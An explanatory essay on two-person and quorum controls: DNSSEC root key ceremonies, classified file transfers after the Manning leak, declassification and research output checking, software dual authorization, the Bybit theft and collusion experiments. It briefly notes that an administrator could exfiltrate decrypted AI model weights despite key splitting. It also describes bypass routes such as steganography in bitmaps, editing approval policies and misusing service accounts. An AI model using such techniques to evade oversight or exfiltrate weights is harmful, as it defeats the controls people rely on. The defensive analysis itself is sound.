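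The complete root key exists inside the module, and the crypto officers' credentials only switch the module on, so this is not threshold signing. An attacker who extracted the key from the hardware would not need the officers.

ICANN also planned for the loss of both facilities. Under the arrangement it set up in 2010, seven other volunteers around the world hold recovery shares, and any five of them can restore the key that decrypts a backup of the root key. It makes sense that recovery needs more people than signing does, because recovery should almost never happen and anyone who fraudulently restored the backup could take the root key away.

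A faulty safe lock delayed the February 2020 ceremony by several days. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, crypto officers sent their deposit box keys to ICANN, whose staff stood in for them while the officers watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that the next ceremony could be held later. During that session, ICANN's employees held everything needed to use the root key. The safeguards against misuse were the cameras, the published script, and the requirement that several employees take part.

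Changing the root key takes years because computers worldwide must be configured to trust the new key before the old one is removed. ICANN completed its first change on October 11, 2018, a year later than planned, after data suggested that some network operators were not ready. It generated the next key in April 2024 and added it to the directory in January 2025. It scheduled the new key to take over signing on October 11, 2026, and the old one to be removed in 2027.

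### How large a quorum should be

A higher quorum makes a key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose that each holder, independently of the others, is unavailable 5% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised.

If all three holders must act, the key is usable only when all three are available, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of the time. An attacker must compromise all three, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008%.

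If any two of the three are enough, the system also works when exactly one holder is missing. There are three ways for that to happen, which adds 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 13.5 percentage points and brings the total to 99.3%. But the attacker now needs only two holders, and the probability of a breach rises to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. The same calculation gives these results for other quorums:

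| Quorum | Key usable when needed | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 95% | 2% |
| 2-of-2 | 90.3% | 0.04% |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 0.008% |
| 3-of-7 | 99.999% | 0.03% |
| 5-of-7 | 99.6% | 0.0000065% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes the key about 20 times less likely to be unusable and about 150 times more likely to be obtained by an attacker. Adding people can reduce this trade-off. A 3-of-5 quorum does better than 2-of-3 on both measures, but the organization has to find, screen and retain two more holders.

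In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, held its leadership election on Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to contribute to decrypt the result. This 3-of-3 rule prevented any two trustees from conspiring to read individual votes. But one trustee permanently lost their part, so the IACR could not decrypt the result. It voided the election, started a new one in November, and switched to a 2-of-3 threshold.

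The 85.7% figure understates the risk of a 3-of-3 rule for a key that must last for years, because a share can be lost permanently, while a traveling holder is only temporarily unavailable. If each holder had a 1% chance of losing their share in any year, the key would have about a 3% chance of becoming useless each year, unless the organization kept backups of the shares. Those backups would give thieves more places to steal shares from.

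The breach figures are probably too low, because they assume that attackers must compromise each holder separately. One holder may recruit others, as Walker recruited his friend, his brother and his son. Holders may also use the same model of computer or the same signing software. If a shared flaw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing all the holders, the probability of a breach would be about 0.1% for 3-of-3 and 0.2% for 2-of-3, and the stricter rule would lose almost all of its advantage. Giving the holders different equipment, employers and locations may then do more good than raising the quorum.

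### What happens after decryption

A quorum gives the most protection when the key is used for signing, because the device or group of holders releases only a signature, and the next signature needs a new approval. The holders still have to know what they are signing. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the holders approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

Decryption is different because it produces the data itself. Even if three people must cooperate to decrypt a file, anyone with access to the readable version can then copy it, and the copy can be read without the key. Walker's son, Michael, worked in the administration office of the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and copied more than 1,500 documents for the KGB. The documents were already readable, so splitting the Navy's keys would not have stopped him.

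An AI developer can encrypt its stored model weights and require several people to release the key. But a computer normally has to hold the decrypted weights to run the model, so an administrator who can read that computer's memory or send files from it can take the weights without the keyholders.

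## Human approval of data leaving classified and restricted networks

Once a file is readable on a classified network, its safety depends on who can move it off. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from such a network onto compact discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. In response, the Pentagon announced two-person handling rules that November.

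### Removable media after WikiLeaks

Manning used the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, which works like a private internet for information classified up to Secret. Takai and Ferguson told a Senate committee in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) that SIPRNet connected about 2,000 military sites and had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. These users could open any page its owner had not password-protected. They also had access to some 250,000 cables that the State Department had posted at the military's request.

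Someone could carry those documents out of the building on a compact disc, which holds about 700 megabytes, enough for 140,000 text documents of five kilobytes each.

In the hearing transcript, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012), Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, explained why an analyst in a war zone could burn discs. He said many agencies in the continental United States had closed their computers' ports long before. The Defense Department had already blocked thumb drives, but it accepted the risk of leaving CDs usable because units overseas needed to move files quickly between networks, including those of coalition partners. Those units' mixture of computer systems made monitoring software hard to install, and officials worried more about outside intruders than about insiders.

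On November 27, 2010, the day before that announcement, US Cyber Command ordered organizations on SIPRNet to disable writing to removable media by default. *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010), a notice to users from the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency, says that unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. On December 8, the agency disabled writing to removable media on the computers it managed. To restore write access, an organization had to name the person and the computer and show that a mission required it.

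By March 2011 about 12% of SIPRNet computers could still write to removable media, mostly in areas where forces were deployed. Takai and Ferguson described these machines as few, but one in eight is a lot for a system modeled on supervised kiosks. Ferguson told senators that moving data was "now a two-man rule", but the written statement mentions kiosks with two-person controls only as an example of the restrictions on these machines, so it is unclear how many had a second person. Security software would also report every write and every unauthorized attempt as it happened.

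Contractors received a voluntary checklist for complying with the same order. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* describes a logbook with entries for the person who wants the file and the person who downloads it, but none for anyone who checks the transfer.

Snowden's disclosures in 2013 renewed attention to who could use removable media. Defense Daily reported that officials were considering giving fewer employees thumb-drive privileges, alongside a two-person rule. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of 40 new security measures. One of the 40 was to reduce the number of data transfer agents, the people authorized to move data on removable media, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found in 2016 that the agency had not done so effectively.

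STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a military inspection checklist, still includes a check of whether SIPRNet computers comply with the 2010 order and rates noncompliance as medium severity.

### From request to disc

US contractors use a procedure called assured file transfer to move a file from a classified system to a less classified one. DCSA, the agency that oversees security at those companies, includes the procedure in version 2.1 of its *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020). In a later briefing for contractors, *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, Neto treats version 2.2 as the primary guide.

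Suppose the analyst from the opening example works for a contractor and has drawn the map on a PowerPoint slide. Only a data transfer agent may burn the slide to a disc, and the company must train its agents, appoint them in writing, and keep their number to a minimum. A manager requests each appointment, and a security manager certifies that the candidate knows the relevant classification guides. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), the agent also acknowledges that anything copied from a classified system stays classified at that system's highest level unless it has gone through the assured file transfer procedure.

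The request needs a documented mission justification. A government official has already approved the company's procedure and permitted file formats, but the manual does not require that official to approve this particular map.

The map must leave in a simple format. DCSA permits five: plain text, web pages, and JPEG, bitmap and GIF images. Simple formats have fewer places where information can hide. Spreadsheets and databases must become plain text, which guards against hidden worksheets like the one that exposed Northern Ireland's police staff in 2023. Programs may not leave in runnable form, but a reviewer can examine the source code, and someone on the less classified system can turn it back into a program.

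Reviewers normally convert a file before examining it, but they examine a slide first because exporting it as an image merges its layers, after which they cannot move an object to see or delete what is beneath it. In PowerPoint, the reviewer checks the headers, footers, notes and master slides, then ungroups every object and selects each one with the tab key. If PowerPoint outlines an object that the reviewer cannot see, they move, recolor or delete it. They also open any spreadsheet embedded in a chart.

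Other file types can hide information in different ways. A Word document can contain hidden text, tracked changes, comments and descriptive properties. A GIF can contain several images, and some viewing programs display only the first. The file's name may also be classified.

After this search, someone has to decide whether the visible content is safe to release. The manual makes a subject matter expert responsible for ensuring that this review happens. The expert must know the program and which information about it is classified. Reviewers must examine every file, not just a sample. They must also consider the files together, because several unclassified facts can add up to a classified one. For example, a list of bases and a list of delivery dates might each be harmless but together reveal when a weapon will arrive.

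The agent then copies the map onto a factory-fresh disc, using a known program or command, and makes the disc read-only. They list the disc's contents to confirm that it contains only the map, and compare the copy with the original.

Using a new disc removes one source of stray data, and using a known copying program reduces another. Computers store files in blocks of fixed size, so if the blocks are 4,096 bytes, a 5,000-byte file takes up two and leaves 3,192 bytes unused. That space can contain fragments of other data from the computer's memory, which a person who opens the file will not see.

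Finally, the agent labels the disc with its classification and logs the transfer. The log includes the date, the requester, the file's name, format, and classification, the source and destination, the number of copies, and the agent's name. It must also include the name of a second person, who verified the transfer.

### What the second person has to do

Two authorized people must be physically present throughout a transfer to a less classified system. One agent may work alone when moving data to a system at the same or a higher level, unless the information's owner requires more. The main danger in an upward transfer is malicious software, so the manual requires two virus scans, one before the media leaves the first system and one before the file enters the second.

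| Step in a transfer to a less classified system | Who is responsible | What the manual requires of a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Requester | No separate approval of each file |
| Conversion and search for hidden content | Data transfer agent | Presence |
| Judgment of the content | Subject matter expert | Presence, but no second reading |
| Writing to the disc | Data transfer agent | Presence |
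| Check of the disc | Data transfer agent and verifier | Verification of the transfer |
| Log entry | Data transfer agent | The verifier's name |

The manual recommends, but does not require, an automated review tool in place of a manual checklist. It also does not require the second person to read the file independently. A conscientious verifier may read it, but could also satisfy the rule by watching the agent work and checking that the right file reached the disc.

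Printing selected information and having an expert review it does not count as an assured file transfer, because paper has no hidden layers or leftover bytes. But a printed page can still contain a secret, and catching it depends on the expert's judgment.

DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a guidance page for contractors, distinguishes two-person integrity (TPI), which requires presence, from dual authorization, which requires approval and can include a technical separation of roles. For example, the data transfer agent writes to the disc, but only the security manager or a representative may enable write permission. The security manager can do this without seeing the data being transferred.

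### Approving a transfer and judging its content

Approving a transfer means deciding whether this requester may send this file to this destination, which is separate from judging whether any of the file's content must be withheld. An approver can get the first decision right and the second wrong. For example, a partner may be entitled to a map of the region, but the map may show a secret radar site.

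The two decisions also require different knowledge. A security officer can check the partner's clearance and the mission justification but may not recognize the radar site, while an engineer who recognizes the site may know nothing about the partner. If both approvers check only the paperwork, nobody examines the content.

An insider could change the file between the two decisions, for example if an expert approves the map in the morning and an agent burns the disc in the afternoon. Comparing the disc with the original would not reveal the change if the original had been altered too. Australia's *Information Security Manual*, the government's main set of cybersecurity rules, requires an authorized person to review, approve and digitally sign data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Any change after that makes the signature invalid. When people export the data manually, they must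 check the signature and search the text for sensitive keywords.

A signature cannot help if the reviewer missed something. Human review is much better at catching honest mistakes than skilled thieves, because a determined insider can hide data where no reviewer will see it. In an uncompressed color image, three numbers between 0 and 255 set the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. Changing a number by one makes no visible difference, but it can encode one bit of a message. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high contains three million of these numbers, so it could carry 375,000 bytes, or roughly 60,000 words. The bitmap format, one of the five that DCSA permits, would preserve these numbers exactly. Converting the image to JPEG would destroy the message, because compression alters small differences in color, but other methods of hiding data can survive compression.

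Many organizations now send some files through cross-domain systems instead of carrying them all by disc. These systems connect networks of different classifications and filter the data that passes between them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015), each system needs its own authorization, and a designated official decides for the whole department whether the risk is acceptable. The authorization approves the channel in advance, but the filters or a person must still check each file sent through it.

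Under NIST's control catalog, an organization that adds human review for data leaving a classified or restricted network must specify which data flows a person will review and under what conditions. For example, it might let a filter pass weather readings in a fixed numerical format but hold every free-text report for a reviewer, since a filter can confirm that a temperature is a number but may not detect a secret described in ordinary language.

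Faster transfers make that choice harder. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) presents a new system as a faster alternative to burning CDs for military software developers. A few minutes of review may not matter much when burning a disc is already slow, but when a transfer takes seconds, review becomes the main delay and users have more reason to ask for an exemption.

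### Double review in declassification

The US Energy Department requires two qualified people to review a document before declassifying it. The second must be a derivative declassifier, someone with authority to declassify documents on particular subjects, who checks the document against guides that list what remains secret. The decision concerns only the content, and the document may stay in the same building for years afterward.

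The second reviewer can work from a clean copy, which allows an independent check, or from one that the first reviewer has marked. A marked copy saves time but primes the second reviewer, who can see what the first one found.

The best-known counts of nuclear information released by mistake come from a different process, automatic declassification. In 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered that most historically valuable records be automatically declassified once they were 25 years old. Agencies released them in bulk, and some contained nuclear weapons information that the order did not cover. Congress responded in 1998 by requiring page-by-page review unless records were highly unlikely to contain such information. Energy Department specialists also began searching records already open to the public.

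In August 2006 the National Security Archive, a private research group, reported that the department had surveyed more than 200 million released pages at a cost of $22 million and had withdrawn 6,640 of them. That is about one page in 30,000, or $3,313 for each page withdrawn. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and covers subjects such as the number and location of weapons. Weapon designs belong to a separate category, Restricted Data.

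The true number of mistakes was probably higher. Spending $22 million on 200 million pages comes to 11 cents a page, which would pay for about eight seconds of a specialist's time at $50 an hour. That is too little time to read a page closely. The number of mistakes found also mainly reflects release decisions by other agencies. It does not show how often two Energy Department reviewers miss the same secret, or how long the second review takes.

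Reviewers can also withhold too much. The National Security Archive complained that officials were deleting Cold War missile numbers that the government had published decades earlier. Requiring two approvals makes this error more common even as it makes accidental releases rarer. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the pages that should stay secret and wrongly withholds 5% of the harmless ones. If they work independently, both will miss the same secret page 1% of the time, but at least one will withhold a harmless page 9.75% of the time.

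### Output checking at research data centers

Secure research data centers let approved researchers analyze confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital files, without removing them. The researcher asks to release only a result, such as a table or chart, and staff check whether it could reveal anything about an individual, a step called output checking.

Tables that name no one can still reveal a person's data when combined, and this danger is often harder to spot than a name in a spreadsheet. Suppose one table shows that 20 dentists in a town earned $3,000,000 in total. A later table leaves out the only dentist who works at the hospital and gives a total of $2,860,000 for the other 19. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the hospital dentist earned $140,000. A checker who sees only the second table cannot detect this. DCSA's reviewers face the same problem when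 files that are harmless separately become classified together.

European statisticians led by Maurice Brandt set out widely used thresholds in *Guidelines for the checking of output based on microdata research* (2010). Each figure in a table should summarize at least 10 people or businesses, and none of them should account for more than half of a total. If one factory accounted for $9 million of a town's $10 million in business sales, its competitors could estimate the factory's sales fairly accurately from the total. The guidelines also describe a more flexible approach, in which staff may release a result that breaks a threshold if the researcher can show that it is safe.

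Under a four-eyes rule, two trained people check each output. At OpenSAFELY, a service for research on the health records of patients in England, two checkers review a request independently and then compare their decisions. The second checker sees the proposed output and the researcher's explanation of it, including the steps taken to protect patients, and so has a better basis for judgment than someone who only watches a colleague burn a disc.

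Checking every request twice also takes more work. A checker may need only minutes for a small table but hours for a large set of statistical models, and requests can wait in a queue for days. If a center received 200 requests a month and each check took half an hour, two checks per request would take 200 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a month. Researchers can reduce this work by asking to release only the results they plan to publish.

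Refusal rates are a poor measure of how well the checking works. A center might refuse few requests because its researchers know the rules or because its checkers approve too readily. Many problems also end in a correction instead of a refusal. If a researcher merges two small age groups and resubmits the table, one center could count that as a refusal and another as a revision. A center would need to recheck a sample of released outputs, or plant errors and count how many are approved, to find out how often both checkers miss a problem.

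Software can now do some of the routine checking. In 2023 a British project called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) developed tools for both researchers and checkers. Researchers use modified versions of common analysis commands that test each result against the center's thresholds as it is produced. The software marks the result as a pass, a failure or a case for review. The researcher can fix a failure immediately or explain why the center should make an exception.

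The checker then opens the results in a separate viewer, which shows each one with its status and the researcher's explanation, and approves or rejects each result. The software records a fingerprint of each file so the checker can detect changes made after the test. The automated tests save checkers from counting small cells by hand and leave them more time for the exceptions. But the software tests each result largely on its own, so a person still has to notice when a new table, combined with one already released, would reveal the hospital dentist's income.

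## How software enforces a second approval

A written rule that a colleague must approve every release works only if people follow it. Software can enforce the rule by blocking the transfer until a second person has approved it. NIST's control for this, dual authorization, applies to whichever commands or actions an organization selects. NIST does not specify in the accompanying note whether the requester counts as one of the two approvers, so each organization has to decide. NIST left the control unchanged when it updated its control catalog in August 2025.

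*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, covers more of the engineering.

### The approval sequence

Suppose the analyst's classified network has a gateway, the only machine that can send files to the partner's network. A secure approval takes six steps:

1. The analyst logs in with a hardware key, a small device that proves its holder's identity, and gives a reason for the transfer. Without a reliable login, an intruder could make requests in the analyst's name. Without a reason, the approver could not judge whether the partner needs the map.
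2. The system copies the map into storage that the analyst cannot change. It calculates the copy's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, and records it with the destination and a deadline. Without the hash, the analyst could get approval for a harmless map and send a different file. Without a fixed destination, they could send the map to someone else. Without a deadline, they could send it months later, after the partner had lost its clearance.
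3. A different, eligible person examines the map and signs the recorded details with their own hardware key. If the system does not check that the two people differ, the analyst can approve their own request. If it does not check eligibility, a friend who knows nothing about classification can approve it. If a mouse click is enough, malicious software on the approver's computer can supply the click.
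4. A separate service verifies the request and the approval, confirms that both people still hold their roles, and issues a permission that works once. If the analyst's own computer made these checks, anyone who controlled it could skip them. If the permission worked repeatedly, an intruder could reuse it, which is especially dangerous for a payment or an export of whatever a database currently contains.
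5. The gateway recalculates the hash just before sending the map and compares it with the one in the permission. Without this check, someone could replace the file after the approval.
6. The system records the two names, the reason, the hash, the destination and the result in a log that neither person can edit. Without that log, either of them could erase the evidence, and investigators might never learn what had left.

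Barrett and colleagues recommend a structured justification, such as a support case number, because software cannot easily check a reason entered as free text. When a Google employee opens a customer's payment details, software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A similar check would catch an analyst who cited a project involving a different partner.

The separate service in the fourth step resembles one that Google uses for very risky commands. A production server runs such a command only after it receives a cryptographically signed approval from that service. Because anyone can copy a signed message, a signature alone does not limit a permission to one use. Each permission also needs a unique number, and the gateway has to keep a list of the numbers it has already accepted.

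NIST has a separate control for the fifth step. It tells organizations to confirm, at the point of release, that the information is still what the named reviewer approved, and suggests using cryptographic checksums to do this. NIST's options for protecting the log include a physically separate computer, write-once discs, and a rule that two people must approve any deletion. It also warns that administrators may interfere with records of their own actions, so only some of them should be able to manage the logs.

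### Binding an approval to an exact object

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel of the map produces a completely different number. Cryptographers designed the function so that nobody could feasibly construct another file with the same number.

That protection depends on comparing the whole hash. Each character has 16 possible values, so if an approver checks only the first four by eye, an attacker could make tiny changes to a malicious file until its hash began with the right four. This would take about 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts and less than a second on an ordinary computer. Checking eight characters raises the number to about 4.3 billion, which is still feasible. Software should therefore compare all 64 characters. Even then, neither a full match nor a valid digital signature shows whether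 the approver overlooked a secret in the file.

When a request is for an action instead of a file, the approval has to specify the exact command and everything it will act on. Approving a session on the file server specifies neither, and recording the session is a poor substitute. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record commands, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to review.

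One recommendation is to build small tools that each do one thing, such as installing a particular configuration file. The log can then record that a named person installed a file with a particular hash. Where no such tool exists, an organization can require the administrator to work through a closely monitored intermediate machine and have a colleague approve each command.

The program that carries out an action should not also be able to authorize it. Google's chapter gives the example of an automated system that distributes configuration files to web servers. If a separate party signs each file and the servers check the signature, an attacker who takes over the distribution system cannot make the servers accept a malicious file.

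### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion and says major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The money was in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys are normally kept offline. Three people signed, which met the wallet's requirement of at least three signers per transaction.

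Bybit's signers used a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}, to propose and approve transactions. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe said the attackers had compromised one developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens for the company's Amazon cloud account. A session token is a temporary pass that a service issues after someone logs in, so the hijacked tokens let the attackers get past multi-factor authentication. *The Bybit Heist*, from the Wilson Center, reports that they also worked during the developer's normal hours, which helped them avoid detection.

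Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* dates the attackers' change to Safe's website to February 19, two days before the theft. The new code did nothing unusual for Safe's other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what it did when a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet:

1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
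2. It replaced the transaction's details with the attackers' version.
3. It sent the attackers' version to the signer's own wallet device or program for signature.
4. It put the real details back but kept the signature for the attackers' version.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed every signer the intended transfer. The Wilson Center likewise reports that the page showed what looked like a legitimate transaction with the right destination.

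The signers had actually approved a change of control over the wallet. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and it stored the address of another program that contained the wallet's instructions. The attackers' transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced that address with the address of a program they had written. They could then empty the wallet without another signature from anyone at Bybit.

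Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the attackers removed their code from Safe's site two minutes after the theft, but copies remained in saved browser files. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer and linked it to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Bybit said neither Sygnia nor a second firm, Verichains, had found any sign of a compromise in Bybit's own systems.

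Investigators disagree more about how much the signers could have done to prevent the theft than about how it happened. Rivas and colleagues say the signers approved the transaction without carefully checking its contents, and that a close review could have stopped the theft. But they also show that a signer might have had little information to check. The wallet would have displayed a long string of characters and an operation code of 1 instead of the usual 0. A code of 1 lets another program change the wallet's storage. Some hardware wallets cannot display even these details, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same code on January 14.

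A signer who knew what the code meant might have asked about it, but it is unreasonable to rely on three people noticing one digit when the page in front of them describes a routine transfer.

### An independent view of the object

The signatures at Bybit were bound to an exact transaction, and Ethereum carried it out, but it was not the transaction that the three signers had seen. An approval system therefore has to ensure that an approver's key signs the same object that their screen shows.

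Adding signers would not have solved this problem, because the same altered page could have deceived everyone who used it. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that requiring several signatures guarantees nothing if an attacker can manipulate what the signers see. Each approver needs to view the object through equipment and software that neither the requester nor an attacker on the requester's side controls.

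The approver should open the stored copy of the analyst's map in a viewer on a separate computer instead of relying on a preview from the analyst. That computer should calculate the hash itself and send the hash and destination to the hardware key for signing. A signing device with its own small screen is better because it can show the destination even if the computer is compromised.

The approver must also be able to understand what the screen shows. Bybit used a general-purpose wallet program that could run almost any instruction, so no simple display could explain every possible transaction. Rivas and colleagues argue that a program limited to the transfers Bybit needed could have shown readable requests and would not have required the operation the attackers exploited. Similarly, a release gateway that accepts only a few file formats and a fixed list of destinations is easier for an approver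 to check.

Software can provide another independent check by comparing each request with fixed rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service like this might have prevented the theft. A rule that the cold wallet could only send money to Bybit's own wallets would have caught the attackers' transaction. But the service would have had to check the transaction before the last person signed, or be one of the wallet's required signers. The wallet accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, and the attackers submitted this one themselves.

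Safe has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction details submitted with it. This blocks the exact trick used against Bybit. The check does not protect against attackers who control the web page and make it display false details, so signers still need a second view of the transaction.

Separate equipment is expensive to maintain. Barrett and colleagues describe giving employees one computer for everyday work and a more secure one for sensitive systems. They found that people wanted the same features on both, and that organizations struggled to maintain the second set once management's attention had moved on. People accept tighter restrictions on a phone, and Google has requesters use one to confirm risky commands. The chapter recommends combining this with a second person's approval on a simple web page. The Bybit theft suggests that it would be safer to give the approver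 a separate device as well.

### Ways around the gate

An administrator who can edit the approval policy can release a file without a second person by reducing the number of required approvals to zero, sending the file, and restoring the old setting a minute later. In Google's internal framework, one change to a configuration file can add multi-party authorization to an action, and a similar change could presumably remove it. Barrett and colleagues expect the authorization policy to become one of the most security-sensitive parts of a system's configuration.

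Changes to the policy should therefore need a second approval too, under the rules in force before the change. NIST's control for system changes requires two qualified people to approve and implement them, and both must be able to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organization agreed to. The same protection must cover the list of approvers, the approval service's software and the key that signs its permissions. Several people could share that key through threshold signing.

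Service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, offer a less obvious way around the second approval. A nightly backup program, for example, may be able to read every file on the network without anyone's permission. An engineer who cannot release the map alone might change the backup program to send a copy elsewhere.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that code and configuration meet certain standards before they run on Borg, the system that runs programs in Google's data centers. The check is meant to stop an employee who acts alone from reaching user data, either directly or through a program. An organization also has to prevent people from logging in as a service account, and limit each account to the files and destinations its program needs. Otherwise an engineer can use the account without changing any code.

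One person may also control two accounts. Administrators often have an ordinary account for email and a more powerful one for maintenance, and a system that compares only account names would accept one as the requester and the other as the approver. NIST's control limiting open sessions per account does not prevent this, because it does not cover one person using several accounts.

The system should link every account to a verified person and compare people instead of account names, so that one person with two accounts cannot give both approvals. It should reject approvals from shared accounts. A second person should approve each new account, so that an administrator cannot create one for a fictitious person, and the organization should promptly disable the accounts of people who leave. Account recovery needs the same care, because a help desk employee who can register a new hardware key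 for an approver can approve requests as that person.

### Emergency overrides

A faulty update might make an approval system reject every request, including the one that would repair it. Google provides a "breakglass" mechanism for such failures, named after fire alarms that people activate by breaking glass. It bypasses the authorization system completely, so it has to keep working when that system fails.

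NIST tells organizations to define in advance who may use an override and under what conditions. Barrett and colleagues add several practical rules:

- Only a small group should have access, generally the engineers responsible for keeping the service running.
- For Google's network controls, the override should work only from designated rooms with extra physical security, which the chapter calls panic rooms.
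- Someone should closely monitor every use.
- The teams that may need the override should test it regularly.

Without regular tests, engineers may discover during a crisis that their access to the override has expired. The location rule helps secure the override, because an intruder with a stolen password would also have to get into the room.

An override is harder to review than a normal approval because it often opens an unrestricted session, and the log may record only that someone started one. Routing the session through a monitored machine that can reach only the affected systems, and has no internet connection, leaves a better record and limits what the user can take.

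Prompt review of overrides by someone who understands the work is also important. At Google, a team might go through the past week's overrides at its regular meeting, where colleagues can notice if someone repeatedly uses an override to reach data they do not seem to need. A central security team looks for an intruder who does something slightly unusual in each of several teams. If engineers keep overriding the system for the same legitimate task, the organization should build a safe tool for it, because frequent overrides come to seem routine.

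In many emergencies, a colleague on call can approve broad but temporary access, which is often fast enough that no one has to act alone. Google's chapter also suggests that when the system denies a request, it can give the user a code to use when asking for temporary access. This makes the proper route easier to find, so fewer people will turn to the override. The message should not explain the denial in too much detail, since that could help an attacker work out how to get a request through.

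Overrides for releasing data need tighter limits than overrides for repairing a server. An engineer can usually undo a bad repair, but nobody can recall a secret once the recipient has copied it. A later review can only identify who sent it. An organization could therefore let one person stop all transfers or restore the approval service in an emergency, but still require two people for a release.

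The exception would be when waiting could lead to deaths. If the analyst's map showed a minefield and the partner's convoy was approaching it, the analyst might have to send the map without a second approval. The system could allow this for one file and one preapproved destination, alert the security team immediately, and require someone who had no part in the decision to review it the next day.

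## Collusion between the requester and the approver

An approval system can verify that two different people agreed to a release, but it cannot detect whether they are conspiring to steal the file. The standard reply, as with the screening of nuclear weapons crews, is that conspiring pairs are rare. If each official is independently corrupt with probability p, both members of a pair are corrupt with probability p², or one in 10,000 when p is 1%.

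The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two people act independently. If each is corrupt with probability p, and the correlation between their choices is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the probability that both are corrupt is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises this probability from 0.01% to about 0.11%, an increase of about 11 times.

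Stricter screening lowers the risk but makes p² a less accurate estimate of it. If p falls to 0.1%, the same correlation makes the true risk about 100 times p². Halving the number of corrupt people then reduces the number of corrupt pairs to roughly half, not to a quarter as p² implies.

### A bribery game with one official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the standard argument in a laboratory at the University of Munich, where 192 participants played ten rounds with the same partners. In each round, a client could offer an official up to 12 points. The experimenter tripled the offer, because money is worth more to a poor official than to a wealthy client. An official who accepted could then do the client a favor, which gave the client 16 points and took 4 from the official and 24 from the public. Either other participants or a donation to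 Doctors Without Borders stood in for the public. The instructions never mentioned bribery, and each point was worth five euro cents.

Suppose both players start a round with 12 points and the client offers 5. If the official does the favor, each ends with 23 points and the public loses 24. If the official keeps the money and does nothing, the official ends with 27 and the client with 7, so a purely selfish official would do that in a single round. Corrupt deals therefore depended on the client and the official trusting each other to continue.

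In some sessions two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Any disagreement after that counted as a refusal, so an honest official could always block the deal.

Lone officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each member received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% of the time when they had to share the bribe.

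If the members of a pair had decided independently, the expected figure would have been 25% × 25%, or about 6%. That benchmark is somewhat low, since a large bribe tempts both officials at once. But each had a veto, so two people who behaved as they would alone could not have exceeded 25%, even if they always agreed. Deciding together seems to have changed how people behaved. Clients offered the equally paid pairs slightly more than lone officials, but the difference was not statistically significant.

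Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out how to make money over ten rounds. They turned down small bribes more often and rewarded large ones more often, which taught clients to pay more. In one statistical model, a 2-point bribe succeeded 15% of the time with a lone official and 9% with an equally paid pair. An 8-point bribe succeeded 56% of the time with a lone official and 72% with a pair.

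Discussion also favored the corrupt side. The equally paid officials disagreed at first in 32% of deals, and they ended up doing the favor in 73% of those cases. Pairs that shared the bribe did the favor after 53% of such disagreements. Schikora sorted the officials' messages into 132 statements, and 56% of them argued for a more profitable strategy. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and a partner usually followed with an argument about profit.

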